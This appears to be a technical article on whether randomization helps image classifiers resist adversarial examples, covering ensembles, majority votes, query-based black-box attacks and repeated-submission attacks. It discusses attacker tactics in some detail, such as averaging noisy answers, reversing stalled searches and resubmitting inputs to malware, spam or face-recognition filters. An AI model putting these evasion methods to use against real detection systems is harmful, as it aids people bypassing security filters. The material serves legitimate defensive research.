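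This example depends on the ℓ2 norm, because under the ℓ∞ norm the balls are boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs always share a point. Randomization helps under either norm when five inputs of different classes are arranged in a ring so that each ball overlaps only its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five inputs, or 40%, while a randomized one again reaches 50%. With K inputs of K different classes, where every two balls overlap but no three share a point, the best deterministic accuracy is 1/K and the randomized accuracy is at least 50%, so the advantage approaches 50 percentage points as K grows.

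These constructions are harder to apply to photographs. An overlap occurs when the attacker can turn inputs of two different classes into the same altered input. Tests on photographs usually assume that ε is too small to change the right answer, which rules out overlaps. The 2025 paper notes that without overlaps a perfectly robust deterministic classifier exists, so in principle randomness can't improve on it. Randomness could still help image defenses because the networks people can train are imperfect, but only if those networks have weaknesses that conflict.

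### A majority over enough fixed draws

When classifiers have conflicting weaknesses, a majority vote can often work better than a random choice. Suppose a defender has three classifiers, and any perturbation of an image fools at most one of them. Choosing one at random gives 67% accuracy under attack on that image. A majority vote gives 100%, and the defender doesn't need to keep anything secret.

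Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove a general version. The defender takes t draws of the randomness once, keeps them for all future predictions, and returns the majority label over them. Let |A(x)| be the number of altered versions of x available to the attacker, and choose a margin η between 0 and ½ and a small failure probability δ. If

t = (100/η²) · log(|A(x)|/δ),

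then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of draws, the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool the vote is at most

δ + the share of inputs that some perturbation fools on at least ½ − η of random draws.

If a perturbation fools fewer draws than that, a vote over enough draws is very unlikely to be wrong. The logarithm makes t large enough to cover every available perturbation at once, so the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the fixed draws.

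The vote can be more robust than the classifier it replaces. Suppose the worst perturbation fools a randomized classifier on 30% of draws for 90% of inputs, and on 60% of draws for the other 10%. The classifier's accuracy under attack is then 67%. With η = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the vote's accuracy under attack is at least 90% minus δ.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee in the 50% examples, because an error probability of ½ counts as a loss for every η. In the three-class case it could not give one, since no deterministic classifier exceeds 33.3%. Randomness is therefore hardest to replace where the attacker fools the defense about half the time or more, and there the defense provides only modest protection.

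The required number of draws is also impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and an attacker limited to 8/255 can set each one to at most 17 different values. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.01, the formula gives about 87 million draws. Far fewer may be enough in practice, as the fixed-noise version of randomized smoothing suggests.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the idea on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that replaces three quarters of the filters in its first layer with random ones. They compared a vote over 11 networks, each trained with its own fixed filters, with a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original defense. Clean accuracy was 86.0% for the fixed version and 85.8% for the random one. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the fixed version's accuracy was 63.0% and the random one's was 62.5%. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 67.0% and 65.9%.

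The comparison shows no sign that fresh randomness helped. However, the fixed version's small lead may be due to its use of 11 separately trained networks, which the theorem does not require. AutoAttack is normally the stronger of the two attacks, so the defenses' higher accuracy against it suggests that it was poorly suited to them.

### Where conflicting weaknesses could come from

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao and colleagues propose using randomness to choose among independent problems that the model solves well. They suggest independent patches of an image, separate modalities (such as pictures and sound), and models whose adversarial examples do not transfer, so a perturbation made for one rarely fools another. An attacker would then have to defeat several models or parts of the input at once, and the defender would not have to train the model to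 remove any variation on clean inputs.

Independence alone is not enough, because the attacker may exploit several weaknesses with one perturbation. Suppose a defense classifies an image from one randomly chosen patch. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel by ε and thus attack all the patches at once. Changes to one patch do not interfere with changes to another, so the matching penny gap is zero.

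Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker must divide a fixed perturbation budget among the patches. If fooling the classifier on one patch takes a perturbation of length r, fooling it on k separate patches takes r√k, or twice as much for four patches. Patches help most against an attacker who can alter only a small area, such as with a sticker, because the other patches stay unchanged. Separate modalities help in the same way if the attacker can alter the picture but not the sound.

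Models with non-transferable adversarial examples come closest to the two-classifier example. But the usual transfer test, which tries a perturbation made for f₁ on f₂, is too weak to establish a gap, because the defender needs every perturbation that fools f₁ to fail against f₂, including those an attacker designs to fool both.

A random transformation in front of one shared classifier rarely produces such conflicts, because every draw uses the same weights and training on transformed images teaches the network to respond to all of them in the same way. For example, EOT reduced the accuracy of random rescaling to 0%. When a mixture's accuracy under attack is zero, its members' average accuracy and its gap must both be zero. The attacker could therefore get around any conflicting weaknesses among the 12,528 patterns.

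*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* breaks published defenses and similarly concludes that randomness rarely helps a defense that lacks a principled reason for using it. Diffusion purification may be an exception among preprocessing defenses because its fixed-seed perturbations are almost unrelated across draws, but the size of its gap is unknown.

A defender can reduce the overlap by training a separate model for each transformation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that fewer attacks transferred between models when their input spaces were less alike. It also warns that common preprocessing choices are few enough for attackers to approximate, and proposes encrypting each file with a secret key before the model receives it. This evidence concerns attacks transferred from another model, so it doesn't show that an attacker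 who knows all the models and keys would fail to find a perturbation that works against several of them.

### Randomized ensembles under attack

The most direct test of the two-classifier idea is a randomized ensemble, which picks one of a few separately trained networks for each prediction. *Randomization matters* trained such a pair for CIFAR-10. The first network was trained with ordinary adversarial training, and the second on adversarial examples made against the first. The defense used the first network 80% of the time. The pair had 55% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On clean images, the pair was less accurate than the single network, at 80% compared with 83%.

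The attack followed the average loss of the two networks, weighted by their probabilities. It could calculate this average exactly, without the sampling error that affects EOT against noise. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the attack can still fail badly. For linear classifiers, they proved that each step of the attack is equivalent to a step against an auxiliary classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

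Suppose two equally likely linear classifiers have boundaries at right angles, and an input is at a distance of 1 from each boundary. The attacker has an ℓ2 limit of 1.2. Moving straight toward either boundary fools one classifier, but fooling both would take a move of √2, or about 1.41, so the true accuracy under attack is 50%. An attack that starts at the input and follows the average gradient moves toward the corner where the boundaries meet. After a distance of 1.2 it has moved only 0.85 toward each boundary, so it fools neither classifier, and the evaluator records 100%. Gradient masking accounts for 50 points of that figure, and the rest is real protection.

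If the members' gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel out when averaged and stall the attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that training members to have dissimilar gradients can therefore artificially raise measured robustness. This complicates the search for models whose adversarial examples don't transfer, since such training could make the members' gradients conflict while the same adversarial examples still fool them.

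Their own attack, ARC, takes the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. It adjusts the current perturbation to fool the next member and keeps the change only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise. They prove that, for linear classifiers that all label an input correctly, ARC finds a perturbation that fools at least one member whenever such a perturbation exists. They tested pairs trained on CIFAR-10 by the method from *Randomization matters*, using five network designs. The pairs looked considerably more robust than a single adversarially trained network under the averaged attack, but were less robust under ARC.

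The original figures already contain a sign of this. An attacker could attack only the first network. If that network is as robust as the single network in the comparison, this attack fools it on 58% of images, and the pair can then be right on those images at most 20% of the time. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most 42 + 0.2 × 58 = 53.6%, even if the second network is perfect, but the reported accuracy is 55%. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.8, the same calculation gives at most 48%, and the reported accuracy is 53%.

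These results count against that way of training a pair, but not against the two-classifier example itself. A weak second member lowers the average accuracy under attack, so the mixture gains only if the gap exceeds that loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag's follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), derives necessary and sufficient conditions for randomized ensembles to help and gives a method for finding the best probability for each member. It also proposes a boosting algorithm, which trains the members in sequence, to obtain high robustness with limited computation.

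## Attackers with few queries or many attempts

Premise 5 of the dilemma, that the attacker can find inputs that fool F, assumes a white-box attacker who can compute gradients. Many attackers can only send images to a classifier and see its outputs. Randomness can make it much harder for them to find adversarial examples, even if it removes none. It can also help them, because resubmitting the same image draws a new random transformation and gives them another chance to fool the classifier.

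### Searching without gradients

A score-based attack uses the class scores that some services return with each label. The attacker tracks the margin L(x), which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. It becomes negative when the classifier mislabels the image. Some attacks estimate the gradient of L from queries at nearby points. Others, such as Square Attack, search at random. They propose a small change u, which for Square Attack is a square patch at a random position, and keep it if

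L(x + u) − L(x) < 0.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that Square Attack, with ε at 0.05, fooled an undefended ImageNet network on every test image after an average of only 74 queries.

Each decision in a black-box attack depends on a small difference between two of the model's answers. If the defense draws new noise for each answer, the noise can be larger than that difference. Gao and colleagues accept that randomized defenses make black-box attacks harder for this reason, especially when the attacker has few queries.

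This protection is consistent with their argument, in which invariance means that the predicted label stays the same. If the score of the correct class varies between 0.90 and 0.94 from draw to draw, the label never changes, but an attacker can't reliably detect an improvement of 0.01.

An attacker who can guess the transformation may also be able to avoid the noisy answers. They can place the transformation in front of their own network, average over as many random draws as they like, and submit only the finished image. Success then depends on how well the perturbation transfers to the defended network.

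### The chance of a wrong step

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, analysed how often noise misleads a random search. They split the network into its first layers, h, and the remaining layers, g. The defense adds Gaussian noise with variance ν to the output of h, and the attacker proposes Gaussian changes to the image with variance μ. A wrong step means keeping a harmful change or rejecting a useful one. Their theorem states that the probability of a wrong step rises with

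arctan(−1/√r), where r = (2ν/μ) · ‖∇ₕL‖² / ‖∇ₓL‖².

The first factor of r compares the defense's noise with the attacker's. The second compares the margin's sensitivity to changes in the output of h with its sensitivity to changes in the image.

For small changes, the exact probability follows from a short calculation. The true change in the margin is approximately normal with variance μ‖∇ₓL‖². The two queries contain independent noise, which adds an error with variance 2ν‖∇ₕL‖². The probability that the error reverses the sign of the change is

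P(wrong step) = ½ + (1/π) · arctan(−1/√r) = (1/π) · arctan(√r).

This error rate is 3% at r = 0.01, 25% at r = 1 and 47% at r = 100. It cannot exceed 50%, the error rate of an attacker who guesses without using the answers, so adding more noise eventually achieves very little.

If the defense adds noise directly to the image, the gradient ratio is 1 and r is 2ν/μ. The defender can then raise r only by adding more noise, which lowers clean accuracy. If the defense adds noise in a deeper layer, a favourable gradient ratio can also raise r. Nguyen and colleagues found that this ratio rises after a step toward an adversarial example, which suggests that the defense becomes more effective as the attack proceeds.

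They tested the role of the gradient by adding the same amount of noise to one layer at a time. In a vision transformer, accuracy under a 1,000-query Square Attack was 48.3% when the noise was in the layer with the smallest gradient and 77.3% when it was in the layer with the largest. The pattern was less regular in VGG19, an older convolutional network.

The attacker can reduce r by taking larger steps. On VGG19 with noise in its hidden layers, increasing Square Attack's patch-size setting from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 54.9%. However, the attack also worked better at 0.05 than at 0.1, so the theorem does not capture everything that determines the best step size.

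### Noise against longer searches

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues compared input noise with noise in hidden layers (feature noise) at similar clean accuracy. The table gives their ImageNet results for the stronger of two noise levels, against Square Attack with 10,000 queries. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

| Network | No defense | Input noise | Feature noise |
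|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.4% / 0.2% | 78.5% / 39.8% | 78.4% / 41.5% |
| VGG19 | 74.2% / 0.0% | 71.4% / 17.8% | 71.2% / 22.2% |
| DeiT | 82.0% / 0.0% | 79.6% / 66.0% | 79.8% / 69.0% |
| ViT | 79.2% / 0.0% | 77.1% / 60.9% | 77.2% / 62.9% |

The two vision transformers, DeiT and ViT, lose two or three points of clean accuracy but gain more than 60 points under attack. Yet the analysis assumes that the noise leaves the network's average output unchanged, which would mean that every adversarial example for the original network also fools the randomized one on average. The defense works by gradient masking, which is a flaw in a white-box evaluation but useful against an attacker who cannot see the gradients.

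The attacker can average M answers at each point, which divides r by M. If the input noise has the same variance as the attacker's changes, then r = 2, and the attacker takes a wrong step 30% of the time when using single answers and 13% when averaging ten.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using a VGG19 with 94.9% clean accuracy under either defense. Averaging ten answers lowered accuracy under attack from 58.4% to 23.1% with feature noise, and from 27.1% to 3.2% with input noise. The attacker had 10,000 queries in every case, so the attacks with averaging could take only a tenth as many steps, but they were still much more effective. The ImageNet results probably overstate the protection because they come from attacks without averaging.

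Dashtbani and colleagues found the same weakness in a different CIFAR-10 network. Averaging ten model outputs at each step raised Square Attack's success rate from 56.8% to 82.7% against input noise and from 58.9% to 71.6% against feature noise. They kept the limit at 1,000 steps, so the attacker's query budget grew from 1,000 to 10,000.

When a service returns only a label, an attacker can still search for the decision boundary, but a single wrong answer can send the search to the wrong place. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, measured this effect on HopSkipJump, a label-only attack. When 5% of answers were randomly wrong, the attack's median perturbation on handwritten digits became almost four times as large.

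Their own attack estimates the noise near the boundary and sends more queries where it needs them. It kept the perturbation at its original size and used about a third more queries than HopSkipJump at that noise level. They also tested it against Gaussian noise, random cropping and resizing, and random removal of neurons, and concluded that these defenses offer "almost no extra robustness" to label-only attacks. But the attack may need a million queries when the noise is heavy, which could be too expensive on a service that charges per query.

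### Hiding the scores without changing the labels

Random logit scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues propose, multiplies all of the network's raw class scores by the same random positive number. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the defense doesn't change clean accuracy. It is a postprocessing defense, but it meets Gao and colleagues' strict definition of invariance. Even so, with the widest range of multipliers, the attack that averaged ten answers succeeded on only 42.5% of images, compared with 82.7% against input noise.

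A perfectly invariant defense can therefore obstruct a score-based search, but it offers no protection against an attacker who uses only labels, because it returns the same labels as the undefended classifier.

A defense can also mislead attackers with deterministic scores. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) calculate such scores from the network's own gradients. Their defense leaves every predicted label unchanged and adds about 15% to prediction time. They compared it with other defenses on CIFAR-10, giving Square Attack 1,000 queries per image.

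| Defense | Attack success |
|---|---|
| none | 99.4% |
| input noise | 80.5% |
| random logit scaling | 47.3% |
| misleading scores | 30.7% |

This protection makes confidence scores less accurate for legitimate users. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.11 for input noise. That could rule out the defense in fields such as medicine, where a doctor may need to know how confident the classifier is.

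Attackers can also exploit a fixed rule once they understand it. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, attacked an earlier deterministic defense by reversing the direction of the search whenever progress stalled. On one ImageNet network, this lowered accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. They then designed a defense to resist this tactic and tested random and deterministic versions of it. On the same network, the random version had 66.6% accuracy under the most effective attack and the deterministic version had 66.3%, so randomness again added little.

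Javeri and colleagues tested their defense against two adaptive attacks, one using averaging and one using reversing. The more successful attack fooled a vision transformer on 30.1% of images, compared with 36.2% for random logit scaling. Other adaptive attacks may do better.

### The same input many times

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that a fixed set of adversarial examples no longer makes sense for a randomized classifier, because the classifier may label the same input correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next. An attacker who needs only one error may therefore not need to search at all, and can keep submitting the same input until an error occurs.

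In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If the classifier labels an input correctly with probability p on each independent draw, the probability that it does so on all N attempts is

p^N.

With p = 0.95 and N = 20, this is about 36%. If 100 images all have p = 0.95, a defender who fixes one draw can expect to mislabel about five of them on every attempt and never mislabel the rest. A defender who makes a new draw for each attempt can expect to mislabel about 64 of them at least once in 20 attempts.

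Repeated attempts also weaken the protection that mixtures of classifiers gain from conflicting weaknesses. In the two-classifier example, where any single attempt fails at least half the time, the chance that ten attempts all fail can be as low as about 0.1%.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect for randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes of n copies to calculate the probability that a vote would be wrong. They then compared this random version with their deterministic version, which fixes the noise. As the number of attempts grew, the deterministic version's accuracy stayed constant and the random version's fell below it for every n they tested, even 100.

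The attacker in this experiment resubmitted unaltered test images, so the additional errors came from images on which the vote was already unreliable. A perturbation that lowered p would make repeated attempts succeed sooner.

The comparison makes the deterministic version look somewhat better than it is, because a real attacker could change the image slightly before each attempt. But two nearly identical images with the same added noise will usually get the same label, so these attempts are much less independent than attempts with newly drawn noise.

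### Stable answers help the search

A defender can reduce the risk from repeated attempts by taking a majority vote over several random draws. If there are two classes and a single draw is correct with probability p = 0.95, a vote over 11 draws is wrong only about six times in a million, so 20 attempts are very unlikely to produce an error. Voting helps only if p is above one half. Fixing the random seed removes the risk from resubmitting the same input, since every attempt gets the same answer.

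Both methods remove the variation that obstructed the query attacker. If the defender averages the scores over M noisy copies, r falls by a factor of M, just as it would if the attacker averaged M answers. The defender does the extra computation, and the attacker needs no extra queries. A fixed seed makes the classifier deterministic again, so the two answers that the attacker compares contain the same noise, which largely cancels out in the difference.

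A defender might try to keep both benefits by computing the seed from the image and a secret key. Resubmitting an image would then give the same answer, while neighbouring images would get unrelated noise. But an attacker could get new noise each time by changing one pixel imperceptibly, and then average the answers or keep trying until one is wrong.

The right choice depends on what a query costs the attacker and whether the attacker needs only one error. The experiments all used the researchers' own networks, so applying the results to real services takes judgement. Noise is most likely to help a paid image-recognition service that returns scores, limits requests and looks for long series of similar images. An attacker there may not be able to make enough queries to average out the noise. The operator could also withhold or distort the scores without making the labels random.

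Filters for malware, spam or banned images are closer to the setting Lucas and colleagues describe. A sender loses little when an upload is rejected, may be able to try again from a new account, and can succeed with one accepted file. Votes or a fixed seed suit these systems better than a new draw for each upload. A face-recognition lock that allows five attempts falls in between. With p = 0.95, an impostor has about a 23% chance of getting in.

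Attackers who can download the model or run it on their own device can search with unlimited queries. They are white-box attackers, so the dilemma fully applies to them.
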